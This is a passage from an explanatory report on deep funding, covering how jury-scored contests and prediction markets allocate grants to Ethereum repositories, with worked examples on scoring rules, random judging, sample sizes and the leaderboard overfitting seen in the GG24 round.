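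The rule against negative coefficients helps a little. Without it, the organiser's calculation could add fifty times one variant and subtract forty-nine times another, which would magnify tiny differences between them. The stronger defence is to limit each person to one entry or charge for each entry, though people can evade a limit by opening more accounts. One judge of the trial's write-ups noted that Omniacs DAO had experimented with dummy accounts.

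The rule can also leave honest builders unpaid. If Carl works independently and his list is off by 1.1 on the first question and right on the second, he earns nothing because Ann's list already supplies what his would add, though he is almost as accurate as she is. This encourages builders to try new approaches, but it means the prize doesn't measure accuracy alone.

### Following credit through the graph

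In Buterin's example of a two-level graph, multiplying the weights along the route to one project gives it 0.0466 of the total credit, or $466 from a $10,000 fund.

Suppose a library receives credit from two seed repositories it supports. The first has a weight of 0.10, passes on 20% of its credit and gives the library a quarter of that, or 0.005 of the total. The second has a weight of 0.04, passes on half of its credit and gives the library 30% of that, or 0.006. The library's combined share is 0.011. It gets more from the repository with the smaller weight because that one passes on more of its credit and gives the library a larger portion of it.

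When submissions are mixed, the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose the organiser mixes two lists using Buterin's coefficients. Claude's list gives a seed repository 40% of the total and passes half of that to a library, while Deepseek's gives the repository 20% and passes on a tenth of that. If the organiser calculates the library's share in each list and then mixes the results, the library gets 5.6%. If the organiser mixes the weights at each level first and then multiplies them, it gets 4.3%. The jurors' answers are the same in both cases, so the rules have to fix the order in advance.

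The GG24 contest scored the three levels separately, so a builder could do well on one and badly on another. Omniacs DAO led the public leaderboard for seed weights and was third for originality at the time of its write-up, but did much worse on dependencies. Taking the best list at each level makes sense, but errors still multiply along a route. If all three numbers are 50% too high, the project at the end receives 3.4 times what it should.

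### Who chooses the formula

Gasquez reports in his notes on deep funding that the formula for combining the jurors' answers greatly affects what model builders and projects receive. He wants a clearer process for deciding who picks the formula and why. He writes that in the trial, Huber loss gave about 30% of the weight to the repository of proposed changes to Ethereum, and that jurors did not find weights that large reasonable. Duemelin's calculation with squared gaps had given the same repository 16.8%. On a fund of $170,000, the difference is over $22,000. The formula may not explain all of the difference, since duemelin used only the published training data.

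Huber loss can give a leading project more because it limits the influence of any answer far from the rest, including a modest one. Suppose three jurors give a project multipliers of 30, 30 and 1. Squared gaps produce a combined ratio of 9.7, while Huber loss with a threshold of 1 produces 18.2, because it gives less influence to the juror who thinks the two projects are equal. That juror may have misunderstood the question or may be the only one who knows both projects well. The formula treats both cases the same, so choosing it partly means deciding how much a dissenting juror should count.

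Omniacs DAO listed the scoring function among the things that changed during the trial. The entrant i-anasop explained that in GG24 the organisers first calculated the jury's weights, then added up the absolute differences between those and the submission's weights. If the jury is right, half of this total is the share of the money that the submission would send to the wrong projects.

Scoring by the logarithms of the weights instead of their absolute differences changes which errors count most. Suppose a submission gives 0.1% to a project that deserves 0.01%, and 30% to one that deserves 25%. With logarithms, the first error is about 160 times as bad as the second. With absolute differences, the second is about 55 times as bad as the first. An organiser who cares most about where the dollars go would prefer absolute differences, while one who wants small projects to get roughly the right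 amount would prefer logarithms.

Absolute differences also gave builders a reason to neglect some projects. Omniacs DAO set the weights of roughly the last 29 of the 98 repositories to zero, and its error fell from 0.363 to 0.328. The team concluded that the jury disliked spreading weight over minor projects. A simpler explanation is that the public leaderboard covered only some of the repositories. Weights must sum to 1, so any weight on a project outside the leaderboard leaves less for those on it. Log ratios avoid this problem because the ratio between two judged projects stays the same whatever the others receive. They also rule out giving a judged project zero weight, since the penalty would be infinite.

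Another entrant, collinsaondongu, tested how unequal the weights should be. The entrant described the scoring rule at this stage as Huber loss on log ratios. After scoring the 98 repositories by hand, the entrant kept their order fixed and gradually moved weight towards the top. Every step improved the score until Solidity had about 37% of the total. In the GG24 market, by contrast, the leading repository had 3.3%. People who agree on the order of the projects can therefore still disagree about how to divide most of the money.

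Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, suggests that a good formula should use all the jurors' comparisons, depend only on the ratios between projects, resist outliers, penalise extreme predictions that the data don't support, and have no thresholds to adjust. He suggests starting with standard scoring rules for probability forecasts, applied to the jurors' choices. This would remove the argument over Huber's threshold and stop a single 999 from dominating. But a formula that uses only the choices also discards what jurors say about the size of the differences, which the organisers kept the multiplier to collect.

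He also argues that data should decide which method of setting weights is best. The organiser would compare the lists that different methods produce and choose the one closest to the jurors' comparisons. This could show whether an expensive market does better than an expert who spends ten minutes on the task, a test that Gasquez thinks every such system should have to pass. It could also expose weak contests. For a time, Omniacs DAO had the top score for originality with a submission that gave every repository 0.76. But somebody would still have to choose the formula for measuring which list is closest to the jury's comparisons.

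Publishing the formula before the jurors begin would stop organisers from choosing it because of the projects it favours. Organisers could also show jurors how their answers would divide the money and ask whether they meant that, which was not done for the juror who typed 999.

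## How a market pays out when only some questions are judged

A contest ranks complete lists of answers, so the organiser can compare them using only the questions the jury has answered. A market is harder to settle because traders put money on every question, and all of it must be paid out even though most questions never get a verdict. The payout rule determines whether anyone has a reason to think carefully about a question the jury will probably skip.

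In deep funding, this problem arises in the originality and dependency markets, where the jury judges only some of the repositories. In the third linked market, the seed market, Yeung and colleagues want the jury to give every seed repository a weight, and each token redeems for that weight.

### Question tokens

Suppose a market covers ten seed repositories, and the question for each is how its dependencies should share the credit it passes on. A trader exchanges one unit of money for ten question tokens, one per repository. If the jury judges *c* of the ten repositories, the token for each judged repository redeems for 1/*c* and the others are worth nothing. A full set of ten tokens therefore pays 1, whichever repositories the jury picks.

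Seer's *Conditional Markets* explains that traders on the platform hosting the deep funding markets bet with these tokens instead of money. A question token splits again into share tokens, one for each dependency of that repository. Each share token redeems for the weight the jury gives that dependency, multiplied by 1/*c*. In the originality market, the question token splits into an UP token and a DOWN token. If the jury sets a repository's originality at 0.8, UP gets 80% of the question token's value and DOWN gets 20%.

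Say the market prices a repository at 0.20 and a trader thinks the jury would give it 0.30. She splits two units of money into two full sets. She spends her two question tokens for that repository on ten share tokens and keeps the other eighteen question tokens. The jury then judges two of the ten repositories.

- If the jury skips her repository, her tokens for the two judged ones pay 2 units, so she gets her money back.
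- If the jury judges her repository and agrees with her, the ten share tokens pay 10 × 0.30 × ½ = 1.5. Her tokens for the other judged repository pay 1, so she ends with 2.5 and a profit of 0.5.

The jury has a one in five chance of judging her repository, so her expected profit is 0.1. It stays at 0.1 however many repositories the jury judges.

| Repositories judged | Chance that hers is one of them | Profit if it is | Expected profit | Standard deviation |
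|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Buterin's 2018 scheme for moderating posts returned the bets on posts that Doug never reviewed and paid the rest at face value, so halving the number of reviews halved the expected profit from studying a post. With question tokens, by contrast, the same two units back bets on all ten repositories at once, and all of that money ends up in bets on the few that the jury judges.

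### Who bears the risk

When the jury judges fewer questions, the average reward per unit staked stays the same but becomes riskier. Suppose one unit is $100 and studying the library properly takes $6 worth of the trader's time. When the jury judges two repositories, her expected profit is $10 before counting her time, so studying is worthwhile on average. But in four rounds out of five she gets back only her stake and has lost $6 worth of time. If the risk makes her halve her stake, her expected profit falls to $5 and studying is no longer worthwhile. Cautious traders and those with little money will therefore put less effort into each question.

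A trader can remove most of this risk by betting on every repository. If she has found an equally large mistake in all ten, the two that the jury judges earn her 0.5 each, and she makes 1 unit for certain. Kleros, which runs an online court for blockchain disputes, ran a similar market on films, and its *Movie Score Predictions* advises traders to predict every film if they want to be sure of making either a profit or a loss.

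This advice suits AI models better than people. A model can price 98 repositories almost as easily as one, whereas a maintainer may know only two or three well. Specialists like this can still take part, but if the jury judges five of the 98 repositories, someone who bets on only one makes or loses money about once in twenty rounds. At the 0.01% sampling rate Buterin mentioned in 2024, that would happen about once in 10,000 rounds.

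Longer lists also reduce the reward. If the trader stakes the same two units on the same insight about one library, the expected profit is about 0.01 with 98 repositories, compared with 0.1 with ten, no matter how many the jury judges. The trader can make up for this only by finding more mistakes or staking more.

### Why random judging gives useful prices

A share token and the question token it came from both become worthless if the jury skips the repository. The price of one in terms of the other therefore depends only on what happens when the jury does judge it:

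price = expected payout of the share token ÷ expected payout of the question token = expected verdict, given that the jury judges the question.

This holds for traders who care only about expected profit. If organisers choose the jury's questions at random, knowing that a question will be judged gives no information about its verdict. The expected verdict is then the same for judged questions as for all questions, and the organisers can use the price in place of a verdict on questions the jury doesn't judge.

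The price also includes any bias that traders expect from the jurors. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities during trading, or choosing the jurors afterwards, so that traders have to estimate the true weight instead of betting on the jurors' biases. This works for biases particular to one juror, but if most Ethereum experts overrate the same famous projects, traders will predict that bias without knowing who the jurors are.

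### When somebody chooses the questions

Yeung and colleagues prove their result for questions judged at random, but under the same proposal the jury judges a question when its price swings a lot, when there are signs of manipulation, or when somebody pays for a verdict. Gitcoin, by contrast, describes the jury as "randomly spot-checking" the models.

The triggers direct jurors' limited time to disputed weights, where a verdict is more useful than on weights that everybody accepts. The paid verdict is mainly a deterrent. Anyone who pushes a price away from its proper value, such as a project buying its own tokens, knows that a rival can pay for a jury verdict. Yeung and colleagues expect this to happen only rarely, because the threat should be enough. The verdict can also replace the market price when the organisers divide the money, so whoever pays may get a wrong grant corrected. Forfeited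 bonds or outside funds would pay the jurors for verdicts triggered by volatility.

But paying for verdicts can distort the price. For example, a library's jury weight might be equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50, so the expected verdict is 0.30. Its maintainers know which is more likely and pay for a verdict mostly when they expect a good one, so the jury judges the library 40% of the time if it would say 0.50 and only 10% of the time if it would say 0.10. Share tokens pay out mostly when the verdict is 0.50, and traders who understand this will bid the price up to 0.42. When nobody pays for a verdict, the jury would have given the library 0.26 on average, but the library receives 0.42 of the money. No trader has made a mistake, and nobody can profit by correcting the price.

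Other dependencies could pay for a verdict when the library is overpriced, which would push the price the other way, but they have less reason to. In GG24, a seed repository had dozens of dependencies on average. If one of 50 gets 0.20 too much, the others lose only about 0.004 each, while a library that gets 0.20 too little bears the whole loss. Most dependencies also stood to receive so little that it hardly seems worth paying several experts to correct the amount.

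Volatility causes a similar distortion. Suppose there is a 20% chance of news that would raise a library's weight from 0.10 to 0.50. The jury has a 50% chance of judging the library if the news makes the price jump, and a 5% chance if nothing happens. The expected verdict is 0.18, but share tokens pay out mostly when there is news, so they could trade at about 0.39. The distortion disappears once traders know whether the news is true, but it still matters because the proposed market would run repeatedly and distribute money at current prices.

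Questions with stable prices are a bigger problem. If the jury looks only at questions with volatile prices, the question token for a repository whose price never moves is worth nearly nothing, because a verdict on it is so unlikely, and nobody earns anything by correcting its weights. In GG24, those weights started from an AI model's estimates, which would then determine the grants for most of the list.

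A trigger that depends on prices also gives traders new ways to cheat. They can move a price to the wrong level slowly, so that the jury doesn't review and correct it. If they hold a winning position, they can also buy and sell repeatedly until the price looks volatile enough to trigger a verdict.

### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros tested a price trigger with real money in March 2026. Its co-founder Clément Lesaege, one of the three people behind the deep funding proposal, agreed to watch and rate five of 16 films, and 113 people bet on the percentile each film would reach among all the films he had rated. The five were the three with the highest prices, one chosen by lottery and one he picked himself. The lottery used a number from an Ethereum block, so others could check the draw. The closing prices and his ratings are in Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About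 Predicting Clément's Movie Taste*.

| Film | How it was selected | Closing price | Rating | Price minus rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | High price | 71 | 27 | +44 |
| Alien | High price | 70 | 23 | +47 |
| Bacurau | High price | 67 | 30 | +37 |
| Judge Dredd | Lottery | 54 | 37 | +17 |
| Demolition Man | Lesaege's choice | 61 | 76 | −15 |

The three films selected for their high prices were overpriced by far more than the other two, as one would expect if prices contain errors. A film's price can be high because he would like the film or because traders overrate it, so selecting by price tends to pick overrated films. His own choice turned out better than the market expected, presumably because he knew something that the traders did not.

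Lesaege gave a different explanation for the high prices. He is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, so an average film ranks low among those he has rated. He also tends to watch films he expects to enjoy. Kleros responded by letting him choose all the candidates for the second round, which may help with that bias but would not stop a price rule from picking the most overrated candidates.

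Five films are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but they show how much selection can affect a market's apparent accuracy. The market's prices were off by 32 points on average, compared with 19 for ChatGPT when it had access to Lesaege's preferences and past ratings. Guessing 50 for every film would have been off by only 22. The market might have looked much better on five films drawn at random.

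### Dividing the reward by the probability

Economists call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. The logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper, gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of −0.61 for reporting 70%, −0.69 for reporting 50% and −0.76 for reporting 90%. If an organiser scores only one forecast in ten, chosen at random, all three expected scores are divided by ten, so 70% is still the best report.

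Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) note in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* that proper scoring rules require a ground truth. In distilled human judgement, the jury's verdict serves as the ground truth, so even a perfect rule only gets traders to report honestly what they think the jury would say.

The guarantee fails if forecasters can influence which forecasts the organiser scores. Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A manager will hire whichever of two developers, A or B, the market rates as more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing, because nobody sees how A would have done. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A,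 the worse developer, and pays her for improving the forecast about A.

Their remedy is to choose at random, giving every option at least a small chance, and divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If A had a 5% chance of being hired, the manager multiplies the scores for A by 20. The small probability and the large multiplier cancel out, so the expert no longer cares whom the manager hires. Chen and colleagues also prove that no strictly proper rule exists if any option has zero chance of being chosen.

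The question token works the same way. When the jury judges *c* of *n* questions at random, each question has a *c*/*n* chance of being judged. Dividing an equal share of the money, 1/*n*, by that chance gives 1/*c*. The proof about options with no chance also applies to a trigger that never selects quiet questions, and adjusting traders' payouts cannot fix that trigger.

The two designs put the risk on different people. In Chen and colleagues' market, the organiser's worst loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Question tokens cannot pay out more than the pool holds, so traders and liquidity providers bear the extra risk.

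Chen and colleagues doubted that people would use their own remedy, because it would sometimes make a manager hire the slower developer. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same objection and proposes scoring forecasts against observable proxies, which lets the manager always pick the best option. Randomness does much less harm in distilled human judgement. If the lottery picks a dull question, the jury wastes some time, but nobody has to carry out a bad decision, so the organisers can more credibly promise to follow the lottery. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact odds as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen.

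However, these guarantees cover only one trade at a time. A trader who plans several trades may first mislead other traders and then profit from their mistakes.

### How often must somebody check?

Research on peer grading has looked at how much checking it takes to make people work carefully. In the system studied by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, students grade each other's essays. With some probability, a teaching assistant grades the essay too and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise, the student gets a fixed reward. The lowest checking rate that makes careful grading worthwhile is

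cost of grading carefully ÷ (expected reward for a careful grade − expected reward for a lazy one),

where both rewards are for essays that the assistant checks. If careful work costs a student the equivalent of 1 point, and a checked grade earns 10 points on average when careful and 5 when lazy, the assistant has to check 20% of the essays. If a glance at the length and spelling is enough to earn 8 points, the rate rises to 50%.

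The same applies to models that predict a jury. Looking up a project's fame or follower count is easy, while reading its code takes much more work. The better fame predicts the verdicts, the less a builder gains by reading the code. Question tokens pay out more when fewer questions are judged, so the checking rate matters less than it does for students, but careful work still earns little extra if the lazy answer is nearly as good.

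Gao and colleagues also considered peer prediction, which rewards students on unchecked essays for agreeing with each other. They proved that the assistant would have to check at least as often as with the fixed reward under every such mechanism they knew of that doesn't need detailed advance knowledge of students' information. Students can agree by all grading on length, and persuading each of them to stop takes more checking. Question tokens resemble the fixed reward, because a trader whose question the jury skips gets her stake back whatever the other traders did. She still has some temptation to bet on what other traders will do, because if she buys share tokens at 0.20 and sells them at 0.30, she keeps the gain when the jury judges the question, even if its verdict is 0.10.

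*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) qualifies the case against peer prediction. It cites evidence that peer prediction can do about as well as checking 20% of the tasks when the aim is to minimise payments, people can choose any level of effort, and most already work fairly hard. It also notes that harsh penalties can make even very rare checks effective, but that in most real applications nobody can charge workers for bad answers.

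Markets have an advantage over contests because traders can lose their stakes. That advantage disappears for traders who use Seer's credits, because they aren't losing their own money.

Xu and colleagues show that a contest with fixed prizes needs larger prizes to get the same effort when checks are rarer. In their example, two people compete for one prize, and each person's score is the quality of their work plus noise from checking only part of it. If the variance of that noise is four times the natural variance in quality, the prize has to be about 2.2 times as large as it would be with complete checking.

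### Keeping the triggers without the bias

One fix is to settle bets only on a random sample of questions, and to use the verdicts on volatile or paid-for questions only to correct the grants. Traders would then have no reason to care who pays for a verdict, and prices would again estimate the jury's answer. The organisers would have to keep the extra verdicts secret until trading ends, or traders would copy them. The deterrent would also be weaker, because a project that inflates its own price would lose the grant it was after but would lose its bet only if the random sample included its question.

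The organisers can also fix this by letting the triggers raise a question's chance of being judged and dividing the payout by that chance, as Chen and colleagues do. Of ten questions, they could give two volatile ones a 50% chance each and the other eight 12.5% each, so that the jury still judges two on average. If judged, a volatile question would pay 0.2 per token and a quiet one 0.8, so each token has an expected value of 0.1. In the earlier library example, dividing the payouts by the 40% and 10% chances brings the price back from 0.42 to 0.30.

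However, a full set no longer always pays 1, so somebody has to cover the difference. It pays 0.4 if the jury judges both volatile questions and 1.6 if it judges two quiet ones. The same method would let jurors spend more time on the top repositories, as GG24's operators wanted, without removing the incentive to price the others carefully.

GG24 used neither repair, though parts of it came close to random judging. The jurors' app gave each person three randomly chosen repositories to score for originality, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict*. For seed repositories, jurors chose the three they thought most valuable and received seven random ones, each of which they could swap for another random one. The dependency judgements came almost entirely from maintainers who spoke with Mehta in person or on a call, so a repository's chance of being judged depended on whether its maintainers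 would talk to him. The committee then chose which judgements to accept, which could bias the sample further if people with certain views tend to write better explanations.

Niemerg recommends that a repository receive money only after someone from the project completes the evaluation, in order to get more data from busy experts. If those evaluations covered every repository's dependencies, the rule would also end the selection problem, because traders could no longer bet on which repositories the jury would reach. But the jury would then have to answer every question at that level, so the market would no longer save it any work there.

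## How much a small judged sample can show

The number of questions a jury must answer depends on what the organisers want to learn. A hundred answers may be plenty for choosing between two models but give almost no protection against a single absurd grant. The calculations here assume the organisers draw the questions at random, which GG24's organisers did only in part.

### Telling two models apart

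Suppose two models answer the same judged questions. For each question, the organiser subtracts one model's penalty from the other's. If *d* is the average gap and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how much they vary from question to question, the jury has to answer about

7.85 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

questions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and it reflects two conventional standards: a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally good models, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

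| How much the gaps vary | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| *s* equals *d* | 8 |
| *s* is twice *d* | 31 |
| *s* is five times *d* | 196 |
| *s* is ten times *d* | 785 |

The formula doesn't include the length of the full list, so if 196 answers are enough for 10,000 questions, they are also enough for a million. This is the best statistical argument for the design.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number the jury must judge, because a hard question raises both penalties and its difficulty cancels out in the difference between them. If the two models' penalties have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the jury needs only a tenth as many questions as it would if the penalties were uncorrelated.

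Deep funding is a hard case because its jurors disagree so much. In the trial, even duemelin's best-fitting list had an average penalty of 4.22 per comparison. Suppose one list matches the jurors' typical opinion perfectly and another is wrong by a factor of two on every comparison. With as much noise as in the trial, *s* is about six times *d*, and telling the lists apart takes roughly 280 comparisons. The trial's final ranking used about 221. If the second list is wrong only by a factor of 1.25, telling them apart takes about 2,700 comparisons.

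Picking the closer model in a contest takes fewer questions than proving that it is closer. When *s* is five times *d*, 18 questions give the better model an 80% chance of finishing ahead, and 68 questions give it a 95% chance. If two models are nearly equal, picking the wrong one adds little to the average error. The choice can still matter a great deal to a particular project, because two lists equally far from the jury's answers can lead to different people getting the money.

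### The luckiest of many entries

With more than two entries, the winner's score is partly luck. Suppose 30 models would each get 70% of a very long list right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 100 judged questions, a typical model scores about 70, but the best of the 30 scores about 79. On 100 new questions, we would expect the same model to score about 70. If one of the 30 would get 73% of the full list right, it would finish first only about one time in ten. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it.

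One person can produce the same effect by submitting many times and keeping whatever scores best. Achankun made 62 submissions for GG24's seed weights. For the dependency weights, Omniacs DAO let ChatGPT and Grok change some weights slightly, check the leaderboard score, and go further in the same direction if it improved. The result may be overfitted, meaning that it fits accidents of the judged sample that do not hold elsewhere. In the 2025 trial, kwachunling blamed overfitting for the neural network that earned no points in the final ranking. Gasquez had expected the private answers to reshuffle the ranking, because the weights depended heavily on which comparisons the organisers had published.

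Hafeez Ullah Qureshi's write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* is an extreme example of testing a model on its own training data. It reports a perfect rank correlation between the model's seed weights and a reference list, but the model had trained on that same list, so the score shows only that the model can copy the list and not whether it can predict.

The usual defence against entrants tuning their models to the jury's answers is to keep a second set of answers hidden. Each entrant chooses a final submission, and the organiser scores it once against that set. The winner of a large field will still have been partly lucky. Mixing several good lists, as Buterin proposes, makes the grants depend less on which of them was luckiest.

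### Correcting an average

Sometimes the organisers want a total or an average, such as how much of the money a whole category of projects deserves. They could then combine the jury's answers with the AI's through prediction-powered inference. In the plain form given in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the estimate is

average AI answer over everything + average of (jury's answer − AI's answer) over the judged sample.

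Suppose an AI gives each of 5,000 projects a score out of 100, and its scores average 60. The jury scores 100 of the projects, chosen at random. On those projects, its scores average 3 points lower than the AI's. The estimate of the jury's average for all 5,000 projects is therefore 57.

Using the jury's scores to correct the AI's average gives a more precise estimate than using the jury's scores alone. If the jury's scores have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 20 ÷ √100 = 2, so it will usually fall within about 4 points of the true average. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 8, the average of 100 corrections has a standard error of 8 ÷ √100 = 0.8. The AI has scored every project, so its own average adds no sampling error. The jury would have to score 625 projects to reach the same precision without the AI.

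If the AI had rated every project 10 points higher, the correction from the jury's sample would be 10 points larger and the estimate would still be 57. More generally, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased even when the AI's predictions are biased. Treating the AI's 5,000 scores as the jury's would give a very precise but wrong estimate of 60. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as real observations report too many effects that do not exist.

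A poor AI can make the estimate worse. If its errors had a standard deviation of 30, the standard error would be 3, and the organisers would do better to ignore the AI. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by multiplying the AI's answers by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. The number is near 1 for a reliable AI and 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate is just the jury's average.

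In practice the gain is smaller than in this example, where the AI accounts for about 84% of the variation in the jury's scores and 100 jury answers are as informative as 625 would be without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an AI that accounts for at least 40% of the variation, and finds that 100 human answers are then as informative as about 150. Boyeau and colleagues got a similar gain when they estimated the accuracy of five image-recognition models from a small number of human labels.

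The same method can help an organiser choose between models. An AI stand-in for the jury scores both models on the whole list, and the organiser uses the real jury's answers to correct the result. If the stand-in accounts for 40% of the variation in the gaps between the models' scores, the jury needs to judge about 118 questions instead of the 196 in the earlier table.

Prediction-powered inference corrects averages but not individual answers. The organiser subtracts 3 points from every AI score, so the correction cannot show which projects the AI overrated. After the subtraction, a typical project's score is still off by about 8 points, and roughly one project in twenty is off by more than 16.

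In deep funding, the 98 seed weights add up to 1, so their average is 1/98 whatever the jury thinks and isn't worth estimating. The method could still estimate how much should go to a group, such as all the cryptography libraries, or how much of the $350,000 should pass from the seed repositories to their dependencies. The jury would then set the budgets for groups of projects, and the models would divide the money within each group. This would give the jury real control over the result, but a maintainer with an unfair grant would have no reason to expect that the jury had corrected it.

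### Faults that the sample misses

If a model gives an absurd answer to 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 contains none of those answers about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.366). For a 95% chance of including at least one, the jury has to answer about 300 questions. If the jury finds no absurd answers in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. On GG24's list of 3,677 dependency weights, a 3% rate would mean about 110 bad answers.

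An average score is a poor tool for enforcing a minimum standard on every answer, because including a bad answer in the sample may not be enough to punish it. Suppose a model overstates one project's value tenfold and the jury happens to judge that question. Under the trial's scoring, the error adds 5.3 to the penalty for that comparison. Averaged over 100 comparisons, it adds only 0.05 to the model's penalty. The best-fitting list in the contest had an average penalty above 4, so the model could easily still win, and its faulty answers elsewhere would take effect.

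Organisers can improve their chances of finding faults with stratified sampling, which means dividing the answers into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and 8 of those concern a group of 100 poorly documented projects. A simple random sample of 100 misses all ten faults about 35% of the time. If the jury instead judges 50 from the poorly documented group and 50 from the rest, it misses all ten less than 0.3% of the time. This works only if somebody can guess where the faults are. Organisers must also weight each group's results by its size, or the poorly documented projects would count for far too much in the average.

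Stratified sampling also helps estimate averages. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) shows that when an AI rates everything and people rate a subsample, people should rate more of the kinds of item on which the AI's ratings are hard to predict. For example, suppose half the projects on a list are well known and half are obscure, and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 4 for the well-known projects and 12 for the obscure ones. If the jury judges 50 of each, the average correction has a standard error of 0.89. Judging 25 well-known projects and 75 obscure ones reduces it to 0.80, the same reduction as adding 25 answers to the equal split.

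That is a modest gain for a more complicated procedure. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with AI scores to organise the human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the added complexity. Methods that choose the next question based on earlier answers need particular care. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work in this area assumes the choice doesn't depend on earlier answers, and develops a method for ranking language models when it does.

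Deep funding also faces a conflict over which repositories to sample. GG24's operators wanted more judgements on the top repositories, where most of the money goes. That is a sensible way to limit how much money is misdirected. But if the AI is accurate on famous projects and makes its worst mistakes on obscure ones, a sample designed to find those mistakes would focus on the obscure projects.

To catch rare faults, Buterin proposes a challenge mechanism, in which anyone can dispute an answer and have people check it. A maintainer who knows that an answer is wrong can dispute it directly, whereas a random sample might miss it. The challenger usually has to put up a deposit, so that people don't dispute everything. If the deposit is $200 and a challenger is 80% sure of winning, the reward has to exceed $50 to make the challenge worthwhile. Since most dependencies in GG24 stood to receive very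 little, the deposits would have to be much smaller or somebody else would have to pay for the checking. Challenges also find only the faults that somebody has noticed, so they work best alongside the random sample, which shows how common faults are among answers that nobody disputed.

### Three repositories and 162 weights

The size of a sample can be misleading, as it was in GG24's contest for dependency weights. The public leaderboard scored entrants on 162 of the 3,677 weights, or about 4%, but all 162 belonged to just three of the 83 repositories: prysm (an Ethereum client), hardhat (a set of developer tools) and checkpointz.

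The weights within a repository are related. They add up to 1, so a model that gives one dependency too much must give others too little. Credit is also distributed differently in each repository. In checkpointz, one dependency gets 59% of the credit, while in prysm three dependencies tie at 20% each, and in hardhat the top dependency gets 32%. So a model that spreads credit too evenly will do badly on checkpointz as a whole.

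Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per group and *r* is the correlation between answers in the same group. Here *m* is 54. If the sizes of a model's errors within a repository have a correlation of 0.1, the 162 weights carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, that falls to about six. For judging how well a model will do on the other 80 repositories, the effective sample size is much closer to 3, the number of repositories sampled, than to 162.

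In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant hid some weights from each repository and predicted them from the rest, with an average error of 0.0029. When the entrant instead hid a whole repository and predicted it from the other two, the error was 0.0151, about five times as large. Added up over each repository's dependencies, those errors average about 0.63 per repository, while the same model's public score, which uses that scale, was 0.0175.

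Three repositories also cannot represent the variety of the list. If a fifth of the projects are of a certain type, a random draw of three misses that type about half the time. Another entrant, koonhred, noted that none of the three is written mainly in Rust, a programming language common among Ethereum projects, and considered this the biggest risk in applying patterns from the three to the rest of the list.

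The public leaderboard could also reveal which repositories the jury had judged. Omniacs DAO's AI eventually narrowed its search to a small group of repositories that accounted for most of its gains, presumably because the others did not affect the score. An entrant could find all three repositories that affect the score in about 20 submissions by changing its predictions for half of the repositories, checking whether the score changes, and continuing to halve the group.

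About a week before the contest closed, the organisers published the 162 weights. By then, a contestant called Ash had made more than 50 submissions and could not get the error much below 0.27. With the weights available, Ash built a new model from 22 features, such as how many of a repository's files use each dependency. Its error was higher, at 0.36, but Ash trusted it more because leaving one repository out of the fitting barely changed the error.

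Ash then reduced the public score from 0.36 to 0.0753 by studying the largest errors on the three repositories and writing prompts that asked a language model to divide the credit. The prompt for prysm listed the three leading dependencies with a suggested weight of about 0.20 each, and near-zero weights for several others. Ash describes the resulting weights as the model's independent reasoning, but the prompt already contained many of the answers. Two of Ash's submissions used different methods for the other 80 repositories but both scored 0.0753, because the leaderboard ignored those repositories.

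An entrant called bobs copied the 162 weights into three submissions, all of which scored a perfect 0.0000. Before copying them, bobs had trained each model on two of the repositories and tested it on the third. The largest possible error on such a test is 2, which a model would get if it gave all the credit to the wrong dependencies.

| Model behind the submission | Public score | Average error on a repository it had not seen |
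|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.0000 | 1.34 |
| Neural network | 0.0000 | 1.23 |
| Simple formula with hand-written rules | 0.0000 | 1.60 |

The three submissions also differed from one another. By bobs's figures, any two of them would send between 46% and 60% of an average unjudged repository's dependency money to different places. The leaderboard could not distinguish between them, so the judged sample could not show which division was better.

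The private answers were meant to settle that. Ash labelled all of these scores as public and from before the private evaluation, and bobs expected the hidden weights to decide the prizes. How much the private answers can settle depends on how many repositories they cover. If the 240 dependency judgements counted in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* were weights of the same kind and few more came in later, about 78, or roughly two repositories' worth, would remain for the private ranking.

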